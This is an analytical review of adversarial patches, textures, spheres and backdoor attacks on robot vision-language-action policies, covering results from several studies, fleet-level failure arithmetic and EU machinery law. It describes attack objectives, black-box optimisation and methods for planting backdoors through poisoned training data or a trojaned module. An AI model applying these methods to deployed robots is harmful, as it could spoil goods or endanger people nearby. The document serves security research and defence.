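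The effect of the object's role can be roughly estimated by assuming that a shared texture is as strong as a fitted one on tasks that use the object and harmless on the rest. The plate has a role in two of the ten Goal tasks, so with a clean failure rate of 3%, π0.5 would fail in 0.2 × 69.7 + 0.8 × 3 ≈ 16% of attempts. The bowl has a role in five, which gives 36%. The mean of the two is 26%, close to the measured mean of 25.5%, although the individual figures match less well. The object's role could therefore account for the whole difference on Goal, even if sharing a texture across tasks does not weaken it. With fitted textures, π0.5 also failed almost as often on Goal as on Spatial, which makes it less likely that it withstands attacks on Goal by replaying memorised movements.

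OpenVLA shows a large difference on Spatial too, which the object's role cannot explain. The difference may come from the attack objectives. Chen and colleagues pushed the whole action away from the normal one, whereas Dai and colleagues targeted a single action token, and their textures did little better than those borrowed from π0.5. According to Dai and colleagues, Tex3D also replaces the action objective with a change in visual features for the π models.

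The quality of the optimisation matters as much as any effect of sharing. On these two suites, the texture that Chen and colleagues fitted to one task from a single frame made π0.5 fail in 46% of attempts, about as often as the shared textures did. The permitted changes also differ, since Dai and colleagues could choose any colours, while Chen and colleagues describe limits of 16 to 64 of 255 brightness levels. An attacker who fits ten textures also gets ten separate optimisations.

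### A matched experiment

To measure how much less effective an adversarial texture is when it is shared across tasks, researchers would take one policy and one object that has a role in all ten tasks. They would optimise one texture for each task and an eleventh for all ten together, with the same objective, renderer, colour limits and starting texture. They should run the shared optimisation once with as many updates as each single-task texture receives and once with as many as all ten receive combined, since either could be a fair comparison. They should test each texture on the same starting arrangements, with about 50 attempts per task, and repeat every optimisation from several random starts so that the result does not depend on one lucky texture.

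Testing every fitted texture on all ten tasks would show whether an attack on one task carries over to the others. If a texture computed for "open the drawer" also made the robot drop the bowl, the tasks would have a common weakness, and one texture shared by all ten should work almost as well as the fitted ones. If each fitted texture worked only on its own task and the shared texture was weak on all of them, the variety of tasks would be protecting the policy. Testing textures fitted to two and five tasks would show whether this protection grows with the number of tasks.

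Researchers could test whether learning many tasks makes each one harder to attack by fine-tuning two policies from the same starting model, one on a single task and the other on ten tasks including that one. They would use identical demonstrations of the shared task and fit a texture to that task for each policy. The small policies in *Beyond the Patch* and the study by Patil and colleagues cannot serve as the single-task policy in this comparison, because they differ from VLA models in size and training data and were attacked in different ways.

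## Transfer experiments with one pattern on new tasks and other policies

A black-box attacker who computes a flat pattern on a public model needs it to work on another policy, and often on new tasks too. Several groups have tested this in simulation and found effects ranging from near-total task failure to almost no change.

### Patches among relatives of OpenVLA

Wang and colleagues ran an early study of patches against VLA models. Their strongest attack pushes each of the three position commands towards the end of its range farther from the correct value. They computed a patch on the copy of OpenVLA fine-tuned for the Long suite, and it made the copies for all four suites fail every attempt. With a random noise patch, the failure rate was 28.3%, compared with 23.5% without a patch. A patch computed on the original OpenVLA from photographs of real robots also made every simulated attempt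 fail.

*VLA-Hijack* (Fu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) could not reproduce this last result. When they ran the same attack on photographs of real robots, OpenVLA failed in an average of 36% of simulated attempts, compared with 32% with random noise. Differences in the patch's position or in the optimisation might explain the discrepancy. It matters for every comparison below, because each new study runs the competing attacks itself.

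Wang and colleagues' attack needs OpenVLA's action tokens. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) instead targets the image features that a policy computes before it chooses an action. Its method, UPA-RFAS, looks for the patch that moves these features furthest from their normal values. In each round, it adds faint noise chosen to weaken the patch, then improves the patch on the noisy picture. It also trains the patch to take a larger share of the attention weights, which set how strongly each part of the image influences the processing of the instruction. Finally, it trains the patch's features to resemble phrases such as "pick up" or "left" and to differ from the actual instruction.

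The feature terms account for nearly all of the patch's effect. In one test, the patched policy succeeded in 61.5% of attempts with the full method and in 85.8% without the feature terms. Removing the attention term raised the success rate by 1 point, and removing the phrase term raised it by 2 points. Chance could easily produce differences this small, since each rate comes from 400 episodes.

The table gives average success rates in percent for policies that Lu and colleagues did not use to compute the patch. They computed it on OpenVLA, once from simulated images of the Long suite and once from photographs of real robots.

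| Attacked policy | No patch | Patch from simulated images | Patch from real images |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, one policy for all four suites | 98.3 | 5.8 | 40.3 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, one policy per suite | 97.0 | 43.5 | 61.5 |
| π0 | 92.0 | 86.0 | 83.5 |

The first two rows compare a policy trained on 40 tasks with four specialists trained on ten tasks each. The 40-task policy did far worse under attack. Lu and colleagues also tried six versions of the older attacks on the same policies. Across all the attacks and both image sources, the 40-task policy had the lower average success rate in 13 of 14 comparisons. However, the specialist for Long mostly did worse than the 40-task policy when the patch came from simulated images, perhaps because that patch came from a model trained on the same tasks. Each row uses one training run per policy, and there was no random patch for comparison,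 so the 40-task policy may be more sensitive to any patch. Still, nothing in these results suggests that the additional tasks protected it.

On π0, which does not descend from OpenVLA, the patch cost only 6 to 8.5 points.

Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, proposed an attack that needs only a policy's image and text encoders. (They also fine-tuned the image encoder as a defence.) Their attack, EDPA, tries to break the match between picture and instruction. It maximises the average, over image squares i and instruction tokens j, of

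|cos(pᵢ, wⱼ) − cos(p′ᵢ, wⱼ)|,

where pᵢ is the list of numbers that stands for square i, p′ᵢ is the same list with the patch in view, and wⱼ stands for token j. A further term pushes each p′ᵢ away from pᵢ, whatever the text. π0 failed more often as Xu and colleagues shifted weight from the text term to this image term, so a broken link to the instruction is probably not the main reason that π0 fails.

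EDPA transferred well to new tasks. On the Object, Goal and Long suites, π0 failed in 48% of attempts with a patch computed from Spatial images, compared with 51% with patches computed for those suites. EDPA transferred less well from a pretrained model to its fine-tuned version, as the next table shows (average failure rates in percent).

| Policy | No patch | Random patch | Patch computed on the pretrained model | Patch computed on the fine-tuned policy |
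|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 25 | 47 | 75 | 100 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 3 | 14 | 30 | 65 |
| π0 | 15 | 19 | 24 | 46 |

Fine-tuning thus removed most of the patch's effect on π0. A company that fine-tunes a public model on its own data may gain similar protection, at least against this attack. For the policies with two cameras, Xu and colleagues also pasted a separate patch into each view, which a single printed sheet could not reproduce.

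### A patch that resembles the robot's arm

Wang et al. and Xu et al. both noticed that their patches looked like the joints of a robot arm, although neither designed their attack to produce this. Fu et al. based an attack on this observation. They argue that a policy has to locate its own arm in the image before it can plan a movement, and that it can locate a patch instead.

Their method pushes the image features away from their normal values, giving the most weight to the regions the encoder attends to most, which often include the arm. It also makes the patch's features resemble those of the real arm, alternating with those of words such as "robot" and "claw". They computed the patch on OpenVLA's Spatial copy and tested it on eleven other policies, with 500 episodes each.

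| Attacked policies | No patch | Random noise | Picture of the arm | VLA-Hijack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, three other suites | 29 | 34 | 45 | 100 |
| UniVLA, four suites | 5 | 7 | 10 | 74 |
| CronusVLA, four suites | 8 | 10 | 10 | 21 |

These are average failure rates in percent. UniVLA and CronusVLA produce actions differently from OpenVLA, so UniVLA's 74% failure rate shows substantial transfer. The strongest older attack that Fu and colleagues tried made UniVLA fail in only 18% of attempts.

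The explanation that UniVLA failed because it mistook the patch for its arm is less certain than the result. If it were right, a real picture of the arm should have raised the failure rate by more than three percentage points, from 7% with noise to 10%. Fu and colleagues also found that the attack lost nearly all its effect on UniVLA without the term that disturbs the normal features. Resemblance to an arm may help, but a general disturbance of the features seems to be essential. The explanation also doesn't account for CronusVLA, which was barely affected even though its camera images show the arm it controls.

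UniVLA failed in 81% to 100% of attempts on the Spatial, Object and Long suites but in only 25% on Goal. Goal was also the suite on which π0.5 was most robust to shared textures.

### DRIFT and the first denoising step

An earlier benchmark found flow-matching policies such as π0 much more robust to simple attacks than token policies. Tae and Lee (2026), in *DRIFT*, call this robustness "largely illusory" and argue that previous attacks failed because they ignored how these policies generate actions.

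DRIFT attacks only the first of the ten steps in which these policies turn random noise ε into actions. It looks for the patch that maximises

‖v(ε, o⁺) − v(ε, o)‖²

where v is the direction that the network predicts, o the normal observation and o⁺ the one with the patch. Tae and Lee averaged this over 696 images from the Spatial suite. They pasted the patch at the bottom centre of the wrist camera's picture, over the gripper, where it covered 2% of the image for π0 and 8% for π0.5.

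Across all four suites, the patch eliminated 99.8% of the successes π0 had without a patch and 99.3% of those π0.5 had. Random patches of the same sizes eliminated 3.7% and 6.5%, respectively. One patch made each policy fail nearly all attempts at 40 tasks, 30 of which had contributed no images to the optimisation. An attack on the finished action block, computed through all ten steps, eliminated only 13.2% of π0's successes.

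Without the patch, π0 closed its gripper after about 46 control steps. In five sample episodes with the patch, it did so after about four, when the arm was still far from the bowl. The arm then kept moving with its gripper shut and on average came no closer than 18.6 cm to the bowl.

π0 lost only 77.5% of its successes when Tae and Lee optimised the patch on the first three denoising steps and 79.7% with the first five, although they had expected more steps to make the patch stronger. This happened because the patch's gradients for different steps partly cancel, as those for different tasks do in the averaging argument for image networks. The gradients for the first and last steps point in partly opposite directions (their cosine is about −0.35), so the sum over all ten steps is only 45% as long as it would be if all the gradients pointed the same way. When Tae and Lee removed the conflicting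 parts of the gradients before adding them, the attacks on three and five steps reached 100% again.

Conflicting gradients can therefore weaken a universal patch considerably. The same patch still works on 40 tasks, which suggests that gradients from different tasks conflict much less than gradients from different denoising steps, although Tae and Lee did not measure this.

"First step" refers only to how Tae and Lee computed the patch. During an episode the patch is in the image at all ten steps, so the failures do not show that an error in the first step alone is enough to make the policy fail. In a separate test, the policy saw the patch at a single step. The error from an early step shrank at first and then grew about threefold by the end. They measured this error in the predicted directions, not in failed tasks.

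The claim that the policy's robustness is illusory holds for an attacker who has the policy's parameters and can put a pattern in a fixed part of the wrist image. These conditions are unusually favourable to the attacker. A sticker on the gripper moves with the camera, so it looks nearly the same in every frame of every task, while a plate on the table appears to change size and angle. The simulated patch also had perfect colours and no shadows.

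π0.5 was robust to a patch computed on π0, losing only 8.9% of its successes, hardly more than the 6.5% it lost to a random patch of the same size. π0 lost 24.7% of its successes to a patch computed on π0.5. Tae and Lee conclude that the two policies share the weakness but that attacking each one requires its own pattern.

### One patch under the target object

In *One Patch, Many Policies*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) found much stronger transfer with a different arrangement. Their object-associated patch is a 25 cm × 25 cm sheet that lies on the table under an object the robot has to move. They computed it on FastWAM, a world action model, and tested it unchanged on two other world action models (LaWAM and Cosmos Policy) and two VLA models (OpenVLA-OFT and π0).

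The optimisation used demonstrations of the ten Long tasks, with the sheet under the first movable object named in each instruction. The method computes where the sheet's corners appear in the external and wrist camera images. It pastes in the pattern only where the sheet is closer to the camera than the rest of the scene, so the gripper and the object still cover it. In-plane rotation, brightness and contrast vary at random.

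FastWAM plans 32 actions at a time. Just before it turns them into movement commands, it holds a list of numbers for each. Liu and colleagues compared these lists with and without the patch, H_p and H_c, and maximised one of two distances:

RMS(H_p − H_c)/RMS(H_c) or 1 − cos(H_p, H_c),

where RMS is the root of the mean square. The RMS version rewards any large change and the cosine version only a change of direction. Neither tells the robot which wrong movement to make, so the attacker needs no separate target for each task.

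In the tests, the simulator drew the sheet as part of the scene, so the results do not depend on the renderer used in the optimisation, whereas UniTexture's results may. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over the four suites, with 400 episodes per figure.

| Policy | No patch | Random patch | UPA-RFAS | TAPDreamer | DRIFT | Object patch, RMS | Object patch, cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
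| FastWAM (used for the optimisation) | 95.5 | 62.3 | 48.8 | 41.5 | 40.8 | 35.3 | 32.5 |
| LaWAM | 99.0 | 92.3 | 81.0 | 88.5 | 56.0 | 41.8 | 36.8 |
| Cosmos Policy | 98.5 | 86.0 | 74.5 | 82.0 | 45.0 | 41.3 | 38.8 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.3 | 87.5 | 66.3 | 84.8 | 55.3 | 49.3 | 50.0 |
| π0 | 93.0 | 76.3 | 49.0 | 74.5 | 34.8 | 24.3 | 26.0 |

π0 succeeded in 93% of attempts without a patch, 76% with a random one and 24% with the RMS version. The attackers never used π0's parameters, yet it did worse than FastWAM itself.

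In this table, the random patch accounts for 33 of the 60 points FastWAM lost with the RMS version, so more than half of the drop comes from having any noisy sheet under the object. On the Spatial suite, FastWAM's success rate was 55% with the random patch, 58% with the RMS version and 49% with the cosine version. With 100 episodes each, neither optimised patch differs clearly from the random one. For the other four policies, the optimised pattern lowered success by 38 to 52 points more than the random patch did. Optimisation therefore added least on FastWAM, the policy that supplied the gradients, partly because the random patch had already lowered its success so much.

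As with UniTexture, random noise may be too mild a control, because each cell in the sheet's 50 by 50 grid is only half a centimetre wide.

Success varied more between suites than between policies. The next table averages over the five policies.

| Suite | No patch (%) | Random patch (%) | Object patch, RMS (%) | Object patch, cosine (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long (used for the optimisation) | 92.4 | 61.4 | 11.2 | 11.4 |
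| Object | 98.8 | 90.4 | 18.8 | 17.4 |
| Spatial | 97.6 | 84.0 | 64.2 | 62.0 |
| Goal | 97.0 | 87.6 | 59.2 | 56.4 |

Liu and colleagues held the Object suite out of the optimisation, and the patch worked almost as well there as on Long. But every Object task is to put groceries in a basket, as are three of the ten Long tasks. The patch was much weaker on Spatial and Goal. Every Spatial task is to put a bowl on a plate, which is not the goal of any Long task. In this experiment, new kinds of task weakened the patch more than new policies did, whereas Tae and Lee found the reverse.

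Liu and colleagues adapted the other attacks in the policy table to FastWAM and placed them under the object. In *TAPDreamer*, Lu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) reduced FastWAM's success on the same 40 tasks from 97.7% to 0% with their original patch, but success was still 41.5% with the adapted version. The original patch stayed in one corner of the external camera's image, while the adapted one lies on the table, where it appears at an angle and objects partly hide it. Either this harder setting or a weak adaptation could explain the difference.

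By contrast, UPA-RFAS did more damage when it was computed on FastWAM and placed under the target, reducing π0's success from 92% to 49%, than when it was computed on OpenVLA and placed away from the objects, which reduced it only to 86%. DRIFT also did far more damage to π0 here than when Tae and Lee transferred it from π0.5, and it came within 11 percentage points of the RMS version on π0 and within 6 on OpenVLA-OFT. Much of the transfer that Liu and colleagues report may therefore come from the size and position of the sheet, and perhaps from the choice of FastWAM, rather than from their objective.

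### Moving the sheet

Liu and colleagues then placed the same sheet at three fixed positions on the table, regardless of where the objects were. Averaged over the five policies, success with the RMS version was 80% at the lower left, 72% in the centre and 85% at the lower right, compared with 38% under the target. Away from the target, the optimised sheet was about as harmful as a random sheet placed under the target (81% success).

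They take this as evidence that the link to the object matters. However, they had optimised the pattern for the position under the object and not for the others. A patch optimised for the centre of the table might do much better there. They also didn't test a random sheet at the three positions, so it is unclear how much of the remaining damage the pattern caused. In either case, an attacker has to put this sheet in the right place.

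Liu and colleagues also tested six Long tasks in which the robot has to move two objects, and moved the sheet from under the first object to under the second. In 300 episodes per version, the robots completed the whole task 10 times with the RMS version and 7 times with the cosine version. The robot still did what the task required with the first object in 253 of the 290 RMS failures (87%) and 265 of the 293 cosine failures (90%). These shares were lowest for π0, at 63% and 69% respectively.

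An attacker can therefore choose which object the robot fails with by moving the sheet, without computing a new pattern. The evidence for this is narrower than for the main results. All six tasks come from the suite used for the optimisation, and Liu and colleagues don't report success rates for these tasks without a sheet or with a random sheet under the second object. On Long as a whole, a random sheet cut FastWAM's success from 93% to 42% and π0's from 85% to 44%, so a random sheet under the second object might have caused many of the same failures.

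### Shared features and other explanations for transfer

Transfer is easiest to explain when two policies contain the same part. TAPDreamer uses a patch that maximises the change in the output of a public image encoder, which several world action models reuse. Making the patch required only six frames from one task. It lowered the success of FastWAM and also cut that of two versions of another model, DreamWAM, from about 98% to 1.5% or less. Lu, Jiang and colleagues traced how this happens inside the encoder. The share of the change in the features (measured by squared size) that lay outside the patch's own area rose from less than 1% before an attention layer to 71% after it. After the layer, the change was nearly identical at all positions outside the patch, and much of it recurred in other scenes. The change from a random patch stayed almost entirely within its own area.

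Differently built policies need another explanation. Lu, Yu and colleagues suggest that such policies learn similar features, so that a simple linear map A turns one policy's features into approximately the other's. They found that a linear map accounts for about 65% of the variation in a target's features. From this assumption they prove that if a patch moves the first policy's features by Δz, it moves the second's by Δg with

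‖Δg‖ ≥ σ_min ‖Δz‖ − e,

where σ_min is the smallest factor by which A can shrink a change and e is the largest error that the linear map leaves. The guarantee is weak in practice. If A removes even one direction entirely, σ_min is zero and the bound says nothing. This is likely when the two policies share only some of their features, as Lu and colleagues themselves describe. A shift in the features also need not change the robot's movement.

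The same sheet could make two policies fail even if they differ in most of what they compute. In a linear model, let c be the cosine between the two policies' gradients with respect to the sheet's colours. A pattern computed on one policy then has c times the effect on the other that an equally strong pattern computed for that other policy would have. The sheet has 7,500 colour values, as many as the plate in the earlier comparison of random and adversarial patterns, so a random pattern has about 1/87 of the effect of one computed for the policy. With c = 0.1, the transferred pattern is still about nine times as effective as a random one.

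This modest agreement could come from similar training. The policies learned LIBERO from similar demonstrations, with the same objects, tables and camera positions, and none of these transfer tests used a target policy trained for a different robot or a different set of scenes. Alternatively, the optimised sheet may hide the outline of the object on it better than noise does, which would impair almost any policy, even if the policies had no features in common beyond edges and contrast.

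The relocation test favours a local effect of this kind, because the robots mostly had no trouble with the first object. They should have had trouble with it too if the sheet shifted features across the whole scene, as the TAPDreamer patch does.

The results for the π models are still hard to explain if policies share a common representation. π0.5 is the direct successor of π0, yet a patch that ruins one barely affects the other, while a sheet computed on FastWAM, a very different model, ruins π0. DRIFT's small sticker may exploit details that differ between the two π models, while the larger sheet may exploit something cruder. Alternatively, π0 may simply be fragile, since even a random sheet lowers its performance by 17 points. Textures computed for OpenVLA had almost no effect on π0.5 in the experiments of Dai and colleagues, but Liu and colleagues did not test their sheet on it. Doing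 so would help show whether one pattern can defeat the stronger policies or only those that tolerate little visual change.

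## Physical trials and what a reusable adversarial object means in deployment

A pattern that works in a simulator may stop working on a real robot, because printing, shadows and camera blur change its colours. Liu and colleagues printed both versions of the sheet from their transfer experiments, and both disrupted a real robot's tasks. In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested an object that has no part in any task. Their Universal Adversarial Object is a sphere with a radius of 3 cm and a computed surface pattern, and it only has to be within view of the robot's cameras.

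### A sphere computed from the policies' outputs

Yang and colleagues computed one pattern to work on two policies, π0 and RDT. RDT has 1.2 billion parameters and generates actions by diffusion. They used only the policies' outputs, not their gradients. The pattern consists of 128 by 128 pixels with three colour values each, or 49,152 numbers. At each update, the method draws a list Δ that contains +1 or −1 at random for each number. It runs one simulated episode with the pattern P + cΔ and one with P − cΔ, where c is small, and estimates the gradient of the loss L as

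(L(P + cΔ) − L(P − cΔ))/(2c) × Δ.

The pattern then moves towards whichever version had the lower loss. The largest part of the loss, with a weight of 0.45, rewards failed tasks. Other parts reward distance from the robot's normal path (0.30) and abrupt changes of direction (0.20), and a small one keeps the pattern smooth (0.05). (As printed, the parts for failed tasks and distance have the wrong sign for a method that lowers the loss.)

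The method makes 500 updates for each of 26 combinations of policy and task, or 13,000 in total, which requires at least 26,000 episodes. Each pair of episodes gives very little information about 49,152 numbers. In a noise-free linear model where every combination has the same gradient, the average of 13,000 estimates would have a cosine of √(13,000/(13,000 + 49,152)) ≈ 0.46 with the true gradient. The pattern would have a little under half the effect of an equally strong one computed from the gradient. An attacker therefore does not need the policy's parameters, but must be able to run the policy many thousands of times in a realistic simulation.

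### Results in simulation

The simulated robot was an Aloha, which has two arms, a camera overhead and one on each wrist. Yang and colleagues chose 13 tasks with high success rates from the RoboTwin simulator's 50, such as opening a laptop and picking up two bottles. Easy scenes have a clean table, while hard scenes have irrelevant objects and random lighting and materials. The sphere lay in a random place in each test.

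The table gives the mean success rates over the 13 tasks and the drop when different numbers of cameras could see the sphere. Some of Yang and colleagues' printed averages do not match their own task figures (for example, 57.1% instead of 59.5% for RDT on easy scenes), so the two success columns are recalculated from those figures. The printed drops are correct.

| Policy and scenes | Success without sphere (%) | Success with sphere (%) | Drop, three cameras (points) | Drop, two cameras (points) | Drop, one camera (points) |
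|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RDT, easy | 59.5 | 27.2 | 32.3 | 26.1 | 15.8 |
| RDT, hard | 33.2 | 2.0 | 31.2 | 24.7 | 14.3 |
| π0, easy | 76.7 | 36.8 | 39.9 | 31.2 | 18.6 |
| π0, hard | 35.7 | 1.8 | 33.8 | 26.9 | 15.2 |

The sphere lowered both policies' success on all 13 tasks. On easy scenes, each policy lost between 47% and 58% of its successes on every task. This relative measure removes most of the extra vulnerability that Yang and colleagues attribute to precise tasks. π0 lost 51% of its successes at grabbing a roller, which they count as precise, and 47% at pressing a stapler, which they count as tolerant. Dai and colleagues' plate texture affected tasks much less evenly.

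Yang and colleagues optimised the sphere on the same 13 tasks, so these results do not show how well it would work on new ones. The results also leave unclear whether one network performed all the tasks or each task had its own fine-tuned copy. If each task had its own copy, the results would show transfer between related networks rather than a weakness of one multitask policy.

The most serious gap is that Yang and colleagues report no test with a plain sphere, which could also get in the way. Their other experiments partly fill this gap. Spheres optimised only for abrupt changes of direction had the same shape and size but lowered success by just 8 to 12 points. If a plain sphere would do no more harm than these, the pattern accounts for at least 24 to 28 points of the full effect. A sphere with a radius of 5 cm also did less damage than the 3 cm one, although it would obstruct more. They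 attribute this to the larger sphere often extending beyond the camera image.

The sphere still worked when only the overhead camera saw it, with a drop of 12 to 15 points, and when only wrist cameras saw it, with a drop of 16 to 21 points. Yang and colleagues suggest that the wrist view contains more of the information a task needs. But a sphere in that view is also close to the gripper and more likely to get in its way, so a plain sphere would be especially useful as a control in this test.

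### Trials on a real Aloha robot

Yang and colleagues then 3D-printed the sphere, applied the pattern and tested it on five tasks with a real Aloha robot. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Task | RDT, no sphere | RDT, sphere | π0, no sphere | π0, sphere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grab a roller | 55 | 23 | 76 | 36 |
| Adjust a bottle | 65 | 28 | 72 | 35 |
| Pick up two bottles | 28 | 10 | 45 | 20 |
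| Place a burger and fries | 38 | 15 | 62 | 28 |
| Press a stapler | 30 | 12 | 46 | 23 |
| Mean | 43.2 | 17.6 | 60.2 | 28.4 |

They also give "transfer rates" of 81.4% for RDT and 82.2% for π0. These are the shares of the simulated effect that remained on the real robot, though at one point they describe them as drops in success. With the roller, for example, π0's success rate fell 48 points in simulation and 40 on the real robot, which gives a transfer rate of 40/48, or 83%.

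Even this small loss of effect comes from the real robot's lower success rate without the sphere. On these five tasks, the sphere cut π0's successes by 53% on the real robot and 51% in simulation, and RDT's by 59% and 54%. By this measure, printing did not weaken the pattern.

The transfer rates for the ten combinations of policy and task all lie between 79% and 84%, which is surprisingly close. Yang and colleagues do not state the number of physical attempts. Even with 100 attempts per condition, chance would typically shift each rate by 13 to 26 percentage points. An independent replication that includes a plain printed sphere would therefore be valuable. The Franka trials of *Tex3D* also do not establish the effect of plain objects.

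### Random errors and persistent causes

For someone who runs many robots, it matters whether failures are independent or share a cause. Suppose 20 robots run the same policy and each attempts 100 tasks a day. Dai and colleagues measured a success rate for π0.5 on LIBERO-Goal of 97% without an attack and 72% to 77% with a shared bowl or plate texture. At those rates, the robots would fail at 60 of their 2,000 daily tasks without the attack and 460 to 560 with it. If the policy instead lost the same share of its successes as π0 and RDT did on the Aloha robot, there would be about 1,100 to 1,200 failures. The attack figures assume that every robot has a copy of the object in view all day, but a printed pattern is cheap to copy.

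Many ordinary failures don't recur when the robot tries again. For example, a bottle may slip, or the random noise from which a flow-matching policy starts may lead to a poor grasp. An adversarial object remains in the scene, so it can disrupt the next attempt too.

Let q be the probability that an attempt fails in a particular situation, meaning a task and the positions of all the objects. If attempts in the same situation are independent, the share of tasks still unfinished after k attempts is the average of qᵏ over all situations. The table compares three cases for the 2,000 tasks.

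| Attempts allowed | q = 3% everywhere | q = 25% everywhere | q = 100% in a quarter of situations, 0% in the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 unfinished | 500 | 500 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 125 | 500 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 31 | 500 |

The last two columns have the same success rate on the first attempt, but retries solve most of the problem in one case and none of it in the other. Dai and colleagues' results fall between these cases. With their plate texture, π0.5 failed all ten attempts at two of the Spatial tasks, so retries probably wouldn't have helped there, but they might have helped on the other eight tasks.

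Yang and colleagues placed the sphere at random in each simulated test, so their experiments don't show how much retries would help. On a real table the sphere would stay in one place, and the robot might fail every time with it there but never with it ten centimetres further away. Researchers could measure the effect of retries by repeating attempts from the same starting arrangement without moving the sphere.

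The same arithmetic applies when a second robot takes over after the first fails. If failures are independent and each robot fails 3% of the time, both fail on about one task in 1,000. If both run the same weights and see the same pattern, the second will often fail where the first did. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and it can make a backup nearly useless. A backup with an unrelated policy might do better, since textures computed for OpenVLA barely affected π0.5. But an attacker who knows both policies can compute one pattern that works against both, as Yang and colleagues did.

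A dirty lens or a broken lamp can also cause repeated failures, but an attacker can choose an adversarial pattern, copy it and decide where to put it.

Such a large effect is also easy to notice. If failures are independent, the fleet's daily total of 60 has a standard deviation of about 8, so 460 failures would stand out. If only one robot has the object in view, the fleet's total rises to between 80 and 85, which might be mistaken for a bad day, but that robot's own count rises from 3 to between 23 and 28. Operators who count failures for each robot could therefore find the affected table quickly, although they would still have to work out which object was responsible.

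### Failed tasks, injuries and known incidents

None of these numbers is an accident rate. The *DRIFT* patch typically kept π0's gripper well away from the bowl, which prevents the task but is mostly harmless. Dai and colleagues found it much harder to make π0.5 fail by pushing the gripper down than by pushing it up. An attack can therefore be very effective at stopping a robot's work without giving the attacker a reliable way to make the robot hit something.

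The sphere might cause more dangerous movements, since part of its loss rewards abrupt changes of direction. Yang and colleagues measured how far the gripper, with the sphere present, strayed from the path it took without the sphere. The average was 19% to 27% of the distance between that path's start and end. They don't give the same figure for two runs without the sphere, which would also differ because both policies start from random noise. They also don't report collisions, speeds or contact forces, which would better indicate the danger.

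The harm from a failure depends on what the robot is holding and who is nearby. If one failure in 1,000 damaged something, the example fleet would cause damage about once every 17 days without an attack and about once every two days under an attack that raised failures to 460 to 560 a day. The share of failures that cause damage could be higher or lower under attack, because the failures are of a different kind. An emergency stop, or a separate sensor that halts the arm when a person approaches, doesn't use the policy's images, so a patterned sphere would not disable it. These devices protect people from the arm, but they don't prevent a robot from spoiling goods or handing over the wrong medicine.

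Yang, Dai, Liu, Chen and their colleagues report no case in which someone used an adversarial object against a deployed robot. This is weak evidence that no such case has occurred, because their papers demonstrate attacks in experiments and do not survey accidents. An operator whose robot keeps missing a bowl would also have little reason to suspect the pattern on a nearby plate.

### Ordinary objects planted as triggers

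In a backdoor attack, someone tampers with a policy or one of its components before the robot goes into service, so that the robot works normally until a chosen object, the trigger, comes into view. The trigger can be an ordinary household item. It does not need a strange pattern because the attacker has deliberately created the weakness, whereas an adversarial object exploits one that training left by accident.

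*BadVLA* (2025) describes versions of OpenVLA with a backdoor triggered by a red mug. Without the mug, the altered policies succeeded in 95% to 100% of attempts on the four LIBERO suites. With the mug in view, they succeeded in 5% of attempts on LIBERO-Object and never on the other three. Unaltered policies succeeded in 93% to 97% of attempts with the mug in view, so the mug alone did not cause the failures.

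For this attack, the attacker must control the training process. An outside firm hired to train a company's policy would have this control. The attacker first trains the part of the policy that processes images, so that its features change greatly when the trigger is visible and otherwise stay the same, then freezes this part and trains the rest on normal data. The backdoor survived later fine-tuning on a different LIBERO suite, with attack success between 71% and 100%. By contrast, fine-tuning had removed most of the effect of Xu and colleagues' patch on π0.

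*Robot Collapse* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) presents TrojanRobot, an attack on robots built from separate modules. In these robots, a language model plans the steps, a vision-language model locates the objects, and conventional software moves the arm. The attacker supplies only one component, an additional module sold to the robot's owner that passes object names to the vision-language model. When a trigger such as a yellow CD is in the picture, this module changes the names, and the robot handles the wrong object. On a real UR3e arm with 18 tasks, the three main versions produced the attacker's chosen behaviour in 35% to 56% of attempts on average. The attacker needs no access to the owner's training data, but the method does not apply directly to a VLA model, which has no separate step for passing object names between modules.

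An attacker could also just contribute altered demonstrations. This failed in the *BadVLA* tests because policies trained on the altered data stopped working even without the trigger. *ATAAT* (Chen, Long and colleagues, 2026) attributes such failures to interference between gradients during training. Its method avoids this interference and produced the attacker's intended behaviour in more than 80% of cases after poisoning 5% of the data.

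Simple poisoning can be enough to plant a backdoor in a smaller policy. In *Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation* (2026), five altered demonstrations, a tenth of the training set, taught real industrial arms to drop the part they were holding when a common workshop object was in view. One arm, an xArm 6, did so in up to ten out of ten attempts, though with so few attempts the true rate could be as low as about 70%.

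The difficulty of this attack depends heavily on the size of the dataset. Five per cent of a million episodes is 50,000, which would be hard to add unnoticed. For a company that fine-tunes a policy on 50 of its own demonstrations, five per cent is only two or three.

*AttackVLA* (2025) describes a backdoor triggered by a physical object together with a set phrase in the instruction. When both are present, the robot carries out a long sequence of movements chosen by the attacker. The attacker has to influence the instruction as well as the scene to trigger the backdoor, but accidental activation is less likely to expose it.

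### What EU law requires

*Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, replaces an older directive on 20 January 2027. From then on, manufacturers must design control systems to withstand, where appropriate to the risks, "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties leading to a hazardous situation". The regulation does not mention adversarial patterns, but placing a printed object in front of a robot's camera could plausibly count as such an attempt, especially now that researchers have published the method.

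The duty concerns hazards, which the regulation defines as potential sources of injury or damage to health. If a patterned plate makes a robot repeatedly miss a bowl but nobody is at risk, the manufacturer has not breached the duty. The duty does cover dropping a heavy part, because the regulation requires manufacturers to take care that no piece held by a machine falls or is ejected. The backdoor in the industrial arms caused this kind of failure.

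Under a separate requirement, safety-critical software and data must be protected against accidental or intentional corruption, and the machine must record evidence of interventions in its software. This could help against someone who replaces a policy's weights after installation. A sphere on the table changes neither the software nor the stored data, so these records would contain nothing unusual.

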